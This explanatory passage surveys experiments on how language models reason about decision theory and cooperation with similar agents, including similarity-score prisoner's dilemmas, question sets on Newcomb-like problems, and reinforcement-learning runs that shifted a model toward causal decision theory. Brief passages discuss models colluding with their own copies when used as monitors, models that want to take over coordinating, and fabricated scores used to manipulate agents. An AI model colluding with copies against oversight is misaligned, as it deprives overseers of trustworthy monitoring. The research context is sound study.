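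In an earlier prompt, the researchers told the model only that it was X% similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean similarity in style or values, while others took it to mean a correlation between the two answers or the chance that both answers came from the same distribution. The right decision depends on the interpretation, so the researchers rewrote the prompt until models mostly interpreted it one way.

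When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok switched over several levels.

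The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, including 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate reached 70% at 80% similarity, then fell to zero at higher levels.

GPT 5.4 mini did what CDT recommends, and the six models that switched did roughly what EDT recommends. Claude's pattern fits neither theory, because CDT gives no reason to cooperate at 80%, and EDT gives a stronger reason to cooperate at 100% than at 80%. The rates are rough, with ten answers per level, but a fall from 70% to zero is too large to be chance.

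### An equilibrium for similar players

Kundu and colleagues propose a new kind of equilibrium to describe how the models respond. All players start with the same strategy. A player who considers switching assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. The shared strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on that assumption. For two players, this means that for every alternative strategy s′,

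u(s, s) ≥ b · u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) · u(s′, s)

where u is a player's expected payoff, with its own strategy written first.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, there are two cases to check:

- **Both players cooperate and get 2.** A player who switches to defection expects 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2b. This is no improvement if b is at least 1/2.
- **Both players defect and get 1.** A player who switches to cooperation expects 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise, or 2b. This is no improvement if b is at most 1/2.

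Let b be the chance that the partner copies the agent's move. The only equilibrium is mutual cooperation when b is above 1/2 and mutual defection when b is below 1/2. Since b equals p_C − p_D, this is the familiar threshold.

If b is 0, the definition reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the players use the same strategy. If b is 1, it selects the shared strategy that is best for everyone. Spohn's dependency equilibria allow several outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, but here b fixes the players' beliefs about how their moves are linked, so each value of b except 1/2 gives only one outcome.

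Some games have no such equilibrium for certain values of b. In the traveler's dilemma with prices from 2 to 5, a seller gains by undercutting any shared price above 2 if b is below 1/2. But if both sellers charge 2, raising the price to 5 is worth 5b, which is more than 2 when b is above 2/5. So when b is between 2/5 and 1/2, a seller can gain by changing their price, whatever price the two share.

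Kundu and colleagues intend the definition to describe what models do. They take no position on whether a rational agent should reason this way, and a causal decision theorist would say it should not.

### Making cooperation more valuable

If the models weigh the score against the payoffs, they should cooperate at lower scores when cooperation is worth more. Kundu and colleagues tested this by raising what a cooperator gives the other player while keeping the cost of cooperating at 1. In one version, mutual cooperation pays 5 and defecting on a cooperator pays 6. Cooperating is worth 5p_C and defecting is worth 1 + 5p_D, so cooperation is better when p_C − p_D exceeds 1/5. In another version, the payoffs are 10 and 11, and the threshold is 1/10.

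The table compares the thresholds with the scores at or above which Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time. It includes the thresholds that apply if the score is interpreted as the chance that both players make the same move, with the partner otherwise doing the opposite.

| Mutual cooperation | Defecting on a cooperator | Threshold, chance of copying | Threshold, chance of matching | Nearly full cooperation from |
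|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 75% | 60–80% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 60% | 10–30% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 55% | 10–30% |

In the standard game, the models' behaviour fits either reading. With the higher payoffs, the three models cooperate at scores far below 55%, which suggests that they treat the score as the chance that the partner copies them. Their written reasoning supports this, since the models most often assumed that a partner who didn't copy them would choose independently and usually defect.

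Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 1/2, and it did not qualitatively change the models' choices. Gemini came closest to the theory with its reasoning effort set to high, switching sharply at 50%. GPT 5.4 mini still defected whatever the payoffs, and Claude started cooperating at lower scores but still cooperated less at very high ones.

This is the study's best evidence that some models calculate. Concern for its partner would also make a model cooperate more when cooperation gave the partner more, but it wouldn't by itself make the model's choice depend on the similarity score.

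The models don't behave as the calculation predicts in every game. In a public goods game with three players, the predicted threshold is again 1/2, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each partner has a 50% chance of following, there is only a 25% chance that both will. But each follower adds half a point whether or not the other follows, so a player who wants the highest average payoff needs to consider only the expected number of followers.

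The models also do not always interpret the similarity score in the same way. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Gemma always drove straight on at 0% similarity. The reasoning behind such choices was that a completely different player would not do the same, which assumes that 0% guarantees opposite moves rather than independent ones.

Wording also affected some models, even though "20% different" should mean the same as "80% similar". When the researchers stated the difference instead of the similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude never cooperated. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much as they did with the similarity wording.

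### A copy or a stranger who decides alike

A model might cooperate with a similar partner out of something like loyalty to its own kind. Long and Teplica found in 2025 that models change their contributions in repeated public goods games when told that the other player is the same model, identified by name, which could be a sign of such loyalty.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated the effect of the partner's identity from the effect of correlation between the two players' decisions. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. The researchers conclude that when models seem to respond to meeting themselves, they are responding to the correlation they infer.

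EDT would predict this, since a partner's name matters only if it is evidence of how the partner will choose. The result also makes loyalty an unlikely explanation for the cooperation in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt never identified the partner as the same model.

The same study found that an identical instruction to be rational pushed different model families in opposite directions. The instruction may be ambiguous, since CDT and EDT disagree about what is rational. Za and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios after seeing its choices in five to ten others.

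### Similarity inferred from past play

Outside an experiment, an agent is unlikely to receive a similarity score. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to infer similarity themselves. The agents saw either the full history of their games with each other or a record of how both had played against the same scripted opponents. Agents that planned optimally settled consistently into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas where classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

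The researchers explain this with their theory of agents that predict themselves. While planning, such an agent treats its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence about a partner that has behaved like it, as the two copies did in the researchers' earlier theoretical example.

Besides evidence of similarity, a history of play may show that the partner usually cooperates whatever the agent does. That gives a self-interested agent no reason to cooperate, but a language model might cooperate in return anyway, because reciprocity is common in the text it learned from. Using records of play against scripted opponents removes part of this problem, since the two agents have no favours to return, but the records still show whether the partner is generally cooperative. Researchers could isolate the effect of similarity better by comparing partners that cooperate equally often but differ in how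 closely their choices match the agent's own.

Kundu and colleagues avoided the problem by showing the agent only a number. The number then has to mean something.

### Scores that carry no information

In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from a test both agents had supposedly completed before the game. The prompt described the test, gave sample questions and asked the model to think hard about how important the test was for its decision. The tests included decision theory problems, moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and questions about career interests, such as how much one would like to drive a bus.

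The source of the similarity score made little difference. Models cooperated at slightly lower scores when these were based on decision theory, expert knowledge or earlier answers to the same experiment than when they came from the career questionnaire.

For two of the sources, an external process tossed a coin or rolled a die many times for each agent, regardless of the agent's own output, and the score was the share of results that matched. The score was therefore unrelated to how either agent makes decisions, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as it rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

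The models' cooperation was partly defensible. After describing the coin tosses, the prompt still stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar, so a model that trusted this statement over the description had a reason to cooperate. A perfect match over a hundred coin tosses would also be almost impossible by chance, so it might suggest some hidden connection between the agents. But neither point explains why Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in the original experiment when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but could not be displayed.

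An agent that responds this readily to a number is easy to exploit. Suppose the agent sees a score of 90% and takes it to mean a 90% chance that its partner copies its choice. If the agent thinks the score is genuine with probability h, and otherwise unrelated to the partner's choice, the gap is 0.9h. In the standard game, the agent should then cooperate only if h is above 5/9, or about 56%. If it knows the score came from coin tosses, h is zero, so it should defect. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that agents can't verify, because someone could fabricate them to manipulate an agent.

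Even a truthfully reported score can mislead if it measures simple agreement. On yes-or-no questions, where random guesses agree half the time, 75% agreement indicates a copying chance of 1/2. On a test with four equally likely answers, 62.5% agreement indicates the same chance. Copying on the test must also carry over to the game, and a career questionnaire gives little evidence that it does.

### How alike models are

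Similarity can only be a good reason for models to cooperate if they are in fact similar. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people twelve open-ended questions, such as to name a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match another player of the same kind, or to differ from one. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

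| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give any valid answer** | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| **Match the other player** | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| **Differ from the other player** | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Models are much more alike than people are, even when different companies made them. But copies of the same model disagreed more than a quarter of the time when they were trying to match. This is partly because developers usually build some randomness into how a model picks its words. When the researchers reduced this randomness, copies agreed more often in all three tasks.

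Agreement between copies ranged from 27% to 72% depending on what the task rewarded, so no single number describes how similar two agents are. These tasks don't distinguish CDT from EDT, because under both, a player should give the answer that the other is most or least likely to give, depending on the task.

As in Sobel's objection to Lewis, two players can also make the same move without the link between their choices that EDT needs. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when told the similarity was 80%. Two copies cooperating at that rate would make the same move 58% of the time even if their choices were independent.

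Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured the internal similarity of models instead. They fed the same texts to 23 models with downloadable weights and recorded the numbers each layer computed. From these they calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely two models agree on which texts are alike. Across 276 pairs, including models paired with themselves, the average over all layers ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. Models from the same family tended to score higher, but the lowest score belonged to two Gemma 3 models of different sizes, so a shared brand name is an unreliable sign of internal similarity.

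The pairs then played four games that reward cooperation or coordination. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner tried to guess the secret word. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar ones. In a public goods game with two players and five rounds, more similar pairs also finished with more money. The link remained after the researchers controlled for differences in general ability and for whether the two models were identical or from the same family.

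Similarity seems to help models understand and anticipate each other, which could make it easier to cooperate in an actual dilemma. The link was strongest for the early layers, which suggests to Potter and colleagues that a shared grasp of words and meanings matters most. But nobody had told these models how similar they were, so the result doesn't test evidential reasoning. It also doesn't show that one model's cooperation depends on the other's.

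Kundu and colleagues measured similarity between five of their own models on four tests, with 150 questions from each. They calculated one score from how often the models' answers agreed. For another, they showed a model its partner's answers and explanations and asked it to judge how similar the two were, without showing it its own answers. They then had the models play the standard game with these scores. A payoff of 1 corresponds to constant mutual defection and 2 to constant mutual cooperation:

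| Source of the score | Average payoff, agreement rate | Average payoff, models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Personality questionnaire** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Moral dilemmas** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Decision theory problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Expert knowledge** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the expert questions, the models seldom gave the same answers, yet they judged each other to be highly similar. Nearly all the cooperation in that row depends on which score they saw. Two models can reason alike and still reach different answers to very hard questions, so low agreement alone doesn't prove the judgements wrong. But the judgements varied mainly with which model was judging and much less with which model was being judged, so the scores reflect the judge more than the similarity of the pair. Models were also less likely to judge a partner similar when they saw only its answers, without an explanation,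 so a fluent explanation may be enough to make a partner seem similar.

Models may not recognize their own work well enough to compare it with another player's. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models were less than 90% accurate at saying whether they had written a given text.

GPT 5.4 mini scored as fairly similar to the other models on most of the tests, but it had defected at every stated level of similarity. A partner that cooperated with such a player because of a high score would get 0. The partner needs to know how the other agent responds to the score itself, which a test of moral opinions or personality doesn't measure.

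In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied a signal that players can influence. Each player submits a policy that specifies what to do at each level of difference, and both then learn how different their two policies are. A player who submits a more selfish policy also changes the number its partner sees, so even CDT can recommend a cooperative policy. Kundu and colleagues' players cannot change the score they receive, which makes the experiment a better test of evidential reasoning but makes the score a weaker safeguard against exploitation.

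### What the written reasoning can show

Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising its own payoff was an important justification for every model. As the stated similarity rose, the models appealed more often to the symmetry between the players and the likelihood that both would reach the same decision. This argument appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning at high similarity scores, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. By their own account, the models cooperated because it benefited them, though the prompt had told them to pursue their own points.

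Individual answers help explain the patterns. Gemini worked out the 50% threshold in some runs. In one run at 80%, Claude calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, which is right if a partner who doesn't match will do the opposite. At 100%, it argued that both players would recognise defection as dominant and so both would defect. This argument predicts what two such reasoners will do, but it doesn't compare what the partner would probably do if Claude cooperated with what it would probably do if Claude defected, which is the comparison that matters to EDT. At 60%, Gemma cooperated in one run after calculating expected values and defected in another because defection was dominant.

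These explanations may not have produced the choices. When the researchers asked Gemini for a decision without any written reasoning, its cooperation still rose with the score in much the same way, so the calculations it writes down in other runs can't be the whole cause of the pattern. Ballestero and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When they told models that the other player was an identical copy, the models' reasoning about the other player changed considerably, but agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points when the aim was to match and fell by 2 points when the aim was to differ.

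The text can also be ambiguous about what a model believes. In one run, Gemma wrote that the probability of the partner cooperating "is influenced by your choice". This could be a loose way of saying that the choice is evidence about the partner, or it could express a mistaken belief that the choice affects the partner. As Daley and Sadowski noted about people, both ways of thinking lead to the same move.

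The researchers changed the payoffs and the coin tosses, which is more informative than reading the models' explanations. But they didn't ask the models how likely the partner was to cooperate for each move the model could make. If a model gave the same answer for both moves and still cooperated, it would have to be acting on something other than evidence about its partner.

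## Training experiments, and what models say about decision theory

A model's move in one game is weak evidence of its views on how such games should be played. Researchers can get more direct evidence by giving a model decision problems and recording what it recommends. They can also train a model in cooperation games and test whether the training changes its stated views as well as its moves.

### Questions that separate skill from attitude

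In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the set has 537 questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test skill, for instance by asking what CDT would recommend in a given situation. The other 130 have no correct answer and test attitude, many by asking what an agent should do where CDT and EDT disagree.

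Kundu and colleagues, who used the set for one of their similarity tests, give examples of both kinds of question. In a skill question, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model has to say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. If Alice follows EDT, she would take both boxes on seeing the million, so a good predictor would leave the second box empty. She would take only one box with the mask on, so the mask is worth buying. In an attitude question, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma. One chooses first, but the other doesn't see the choice, and the model has to pick a move.

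The attitude answers would be hard to interpret without the skill questions, because a model that takes both boxes might accept CDT or might have misunderstood the problem.

Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second specialist independently checked every skill question, and that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, where guessing would get 40%. The best models now score so close to 100% that the skill score hardly distinguishes them.

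### More capable models lean towards EDT

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher skill scores also agreed with EDT more often. Anthropic has since found the same among its own models. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, describes those results as a near-perfect trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the trend again and adds that both skill and agreement with EDT rise when a model puts more effort into reasoning before it answers.

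The strength of the link varies by developer. In a later analysis by the team that wrote the questions, the correlation between skill and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's, and 0.8 for all developers together, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Among Anthropic's leading models, this preference correlated just as strongly with release date, so anything that changed steadily from one release to the next could have caused it.

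Perhaps all models lean equally towards EDT, and the stronger ones are just better at working out what EDT recommends. One test of this grouped the question set's skill and attitude questions by scenario. A model's overall skill still helped predict its attitude after controlling for how well it understood the scenario, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

The models may also have absorbed the preference from their training text. In a 2013 survey of users of LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, whereas professional philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. Deference to philosophers could also affect the models' answers. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but took one when instructed to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

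The trend is therefore poor evidence that EDT is correct, but it may still help predict how models will treat each other. Anthropic points out that models disposed to EDT may be better at cooperating among themselves, even without interacting directly. That would make it riskier to have such a model monitor its own copies, though it might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

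### EDT or FDT?

The question set scores answers only by whether they agree with EDT or CDT. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. FDT agrees with EDT on nearly all the questions, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. When other researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

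Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they both recommended. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of those.

One of these cases was XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. A scandal costs the agent $150 million. EDT recommends paying once the letter arrives, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, a policy of paying loses $100.5 million on average, and a policy of refusing loses $1.5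 million. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing, and Mythos 5 refused.

However, the model also identified the problem, named the paper it came from and stated which answer the paper defends, so it may have been repeating a view from its training data. Anthropic also notes that it has no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count relies on the model's own understanding of FDT.

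The results for Opus 4.7 fit FDT less well. One of the question set's creators reviewed the answers in which the model did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding questions that also test something else, there were 17. On 13 of these, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing, so Opus 4.7 departed from both. In one of the 13, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion, it chose the equivalent of giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Neither theory recommends this if the tickle defence is right.

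The questions left aside show how hard it is to measure an attitude. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice has written will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist. The model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as an answer for CDT. But a supporter of EDT could easily think Alice doesn't need the warning.

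### Training a model against its own copies

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Several researchers have argued that this should favour CDT, because many of these methods select actions that cause higher reward. In 2021, Bell and colleagues proved a version of this claim for settings like Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. They showed that agents that learn the value of each action and explore enough can settle only on the kind of policy that CDT recommends.

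In August 2026, researchers tested the idea on Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download. It was one of the models that cooperated at high similarity scores in Kundu and colleagues' experiment. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single prisoner's dilemma against another instance of Kimi with the same weights and prompt. In one, two stallholders each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river is the cooperative move. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

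In many of the prompts, the payoffs were 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, and −1 for cooperating with a defector. This is the standard game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. In the rest, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was larger, at 10.

### Why the grades favour defection

Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt. The researchers graded each attempt by the average payoff its move would earn against the other 15. Training then made attempts graded above the group's average more likely and those graded below it less likely.

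Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts cooperate. A cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15, or about −0.07. A defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15, or about 1.07. The group averages 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens in every mixed group:

| Cooperators out of 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
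|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| **15** | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| **8** | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| **1** | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| **0** | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each extra cooperator raises the group's average score, but in any mixed group the defectors outscore the cooperators. Training compares attempts that face almost the same partners, much as causal decision theory (CDT) compares moves while holding the other players' choices fixed. It never rewards a group of cooperators for outscoring a group of defectors, though that comparison would favour cooperation.

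If all 16 attempts make the same move, their grades are equal and training favors neither move. But this rarely protects cooperation. If a model cooperates 90% of the time, at least one attempt will defect in about 81% of its groups, and training will reinforce that defection.

### What a copy's move reveals

Defecting against a copy is not always a sign of CDT. Two instances of a model have the same probability of cooperating, but each makes its own random choices as it writes. As with the trusting and wary players, EDT favours cooperation only if an instance is unsure enough of its own tendency. With the payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the threshold is again 1/2:

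| What the model believes about its own cooperation rate | p_C − p_D | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| **0% or 100%, equally likely** | 1 | cooperate |
| **Any rate from 0% to 100%, equally likely** | 0.33 | defect |
| **Exactly 50%** | 0 | defect |

A model that had seen records of its own play might therefore defect under EDT too. The prompts with a temptation payoff of 10 are even less clear. In those, two copies that always cooperate earn 1 each, but if both cooperate with probability 9/16, they average about 2.5 each. Kimi's moves alone would be an unreliable guide to its decision theory, so the researchers also asked about its views.

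### How Kimi's views changed

The researchers published Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls at three points in the 70-step training run. At the first step, Kimi noted that slashing its price was the dominant choice, but it held the price because it concluded that its copy would match whatever it did. It reached the same conclusion halfway through. At the last step, it still noted that the other vendor was a copy, but it slashed its price because that was the dominant choice.

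The change carried over to questions outside the games. The researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

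Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 several parties, and 3 a stag hunt, while 3 were abstract. This makes it unlikely that Kimi had merely learned to defect when it saw a familiar game. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the skill questions correctly, so it had not lost the ability to work out what the theories recommend.

Kimi did not hold the new view consistently. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. When a question mentioned that LessWrong's users prefer one box and asked whether Kimi agreed more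 with EDT or CDT, training raised the share of CDT answers from 12% to 25%, a smaller increase than for the open question.

### What this implies for models in use

The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible. They trained one model in a very simple setting and made several choices so that they could observe the effect with few resources. Developers are very unlikely to train their models on twin prisoner's dilemmas. They may train them in other settings with several agents, and on a much larger scale, but the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier there. Developers might also easily override it by training a model towards the views they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

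More capable released models have moved away from CDT, which is some evidence that ordinary training hasn't had this effect so far. But those models differ in too many ways for us to tell how training with other agents affected them.

It isn't obvious whether a developer should want models to follow CDT. The researchers suggest that models that secretly want to take over might find some strategies harder if they follow CDT, because they would coordinate less well with their copies. But they also think that agents following CDT may be more prone to conflict with each other, and may miss forms of cooperation that could prevent very bad outcomes.

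### Learners that anticipate other learners

Training can also produce cooperation among self-interested agents. When two agents learn to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma by trial and error, they often end up defecting. Each treats the other as part of its environment and learns which moves score best against the other's current behaviour. An agent that takes into account that the other is also learning can try to influence what it learns.

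Researchers have built such agents in two main ways. In the first, an agent calculates how its own moves will change its partner's next learning step. This requires an assumption about how the partner learns, which fails if the partner makes the same kind of calculation. The second divides the agents into naive learners, which update often, and slower learners, which watch many of those updates and learn to steer them.

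Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that neither method is necessary. They trained small sequence models, which predict or choose the next step from everything that has happened so far, to play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced and had to work it out from the partner's moves.

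The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told them at the start who their partner was, or trained them only with another learning agent, they ended up defecting. The second test also left out the agents' initial training on games between simple programs, so it isolates the effect of varied partners a little less cleanly.

### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that meets many different programs does well if it can identify each one's strategy during the game and switch to the best response. Weis and colleagues trained an agent against only the simple programs and confirmed that the trained agent could do this within a single game, without further changes to its weights.

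This skill makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, a type of strategy Press and Dyson described in 2012. Suppose a player cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated and always defects after its partner has defected. With the standard payoffs, a partner that always defects soon gets only 1 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 1.6. The partner's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives the extorter an average of 2.2. The partner would still do better by cooperating if the extorter lowered its 80% to anything above 50%. An agent that always defected could not be exploited this way.

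To check whether such exploitation would arise by itself, Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the payoffs.

The researchers then paired two agents that had both learned extortion. Cooperation rose during each game because the agents adapted to their partners: each gave the other a reason to cooperate more, and each responded. Training reinforced this, so cooperation also rose from game to game. If both agents had rigidly followed the 80% rule, they would eventually have defected permanently, because neither would ever cooperate after a defection.

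Training with mixed partners combines these steps. The simple programs keep the agents adaptive, and because the agents adapt, each can gain by influencing the other. This also suggests why cooperation failed in the two comparison tests. An agent that knows who its partner is doesn't need to infer the partner's strategy, and an agent that only ever meets one other learner has little reason to learn how.

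One of the two learning methods in the study draws on the theory of agents that predict themselves. The agent learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, and then shifts its choices towards moves with higher predicted payoffs:

new probability of a move ∝ predicted probability × exp(β × predicted payoff)

The number β sets how strongly predicted payoffs affect the probability of each move. If β is 1 and two moves are equally likely at first, a predicted advantage of 1 raises the better move's probability to about 73%. Agents trained with a standard method that doesn't involve predicting their own moves also came to cooperate, so the cooperation doesn't seem to depend on an agent treating its own move as evidence about its partner.

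### Why the two experiments had opposite results

Kimi's copies moved once, at the same time, so they could not respond to each other. Defecting earned at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner did, and more varied partners would not have changed this. In Weis and colleagues' games, the partner saw each move and had up to 99 more rounds to respond, so cooperating could cause the partner to cooperate later. Repetition alone was not enough, since agents trained only with each other still defected. To cooperate, they also needed partners that adjusted to how they played.

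In both experiments, training reinforced the moves that caused higher payoffs. Weis and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the argument that reinforcement learning favours CDT, because CDT recommends cooperating when doing so influences a partner. Their agents were small networks that could not answer questions about decision theory. A useful experiment would be to train a language model in the same kind of repeated game and then ask it the attitude questions. The model might learn to cooperate with partners who can respond and still come to favour CDT.

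Developers can also change what training rewards. Suppose the researchers had graded each of Kimi's attempts by the combined payoff of both players. In a group with 8 cooperators, a cooperator's grade would be about 1.47 and a defector's about 0.53. Training would therefore have reinforced cooperation, even though the copies still moved only once and could not respond to each other.

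## Experiments with people, including people who face an AI

Many people cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma played for money, even though defection is the dominant action. The share who cooperate depends partly on what they know about the other player's move and on whether that player is a person or a machine.

### When the other player's move is unknown

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, facing each opponent only once. In some games, the students learned the opponent's move before choosing. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the researchers told students this was because they had been randomly picked for a bonus group.

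| What the student knew | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|
| **The opponent had defected** | 3% |
| **The opponent had cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the opponent's move** | 37% |

These rates conflict with dominance reasoning. Someone who would defect against both a defector and a cooperator should also defect when she does not know which one she faces. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. It implies that a student would cooperate without knowing the other player's choice only if she would also cooperate in at least one of the two cases where she knows it. At most 3% + 16% = 19% of students should therefore have cooperated without knowing, but almost twice that share did.

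Concern for the opponent can't explain the difference, because a student who cares about her opponent's payoff cares about it whether or not she knows the opponent's move. Shafir and Tversky concluded that when people don't know the opponent's move, they often fail to think through each possibility.

Evidential reasoning would produce the same pattern. Once a student knows the opponent's move, p_C and p_D are equal, so her own choice gives her no further evidence about it. When she doesn't know the move, she may think that a fellow student will probably choose as she does. Fischer's finding that students cooperate more with opponents who seem similar to them fits this explanation, but the three rates alone are consistent with both this explanation and Shafir and Tversky's.

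Some researchers have concluded that such choices violate classical probability theory, and have modelled them with the mathematics of quantum theory instead. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, show that classical probability can fit the data if students can be unsure of the other player's move and unsure students choose differently from certain ones. The usual argument treats a student who doesn't know the move as if she were privately certain of it one way or the other. But Nasu and Maruyama also prove that their model can fit any three cooperation rates strictly between 0% and 100%, so the fit doesn't explain why people cooperate.

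The effect isn't always this large. Only four of the seven prisoner's dilemma experiments listed in *Brainwave Phase Stability* found that people cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's move. On average, 18% cooperated with a known defector, 23% with a known cooperator and 28% when they didn't know. Since 28% is less than 18% + 23%, these averages are compatible with the sure-thing principle.

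### Boxes filled by an AI's prediction

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, turned Newcomb's problem into an experiment with real money. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. They knew that the contents were already fixed, but were not told how accurate the AI was. No system actually made any predictions. In the control groups, a random device determined the contents of box B.

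The table shows how many people gave up the guaranteed dollar by taking only box B:

| Study | AI prediction | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1 (200 people)** | 41% | 26% |
| **Study 2 (601 people), no contact beforehand** | 45% | 15% |
| **Study 2, after chatting with the AI or trying out the device** | 42% | 15% |

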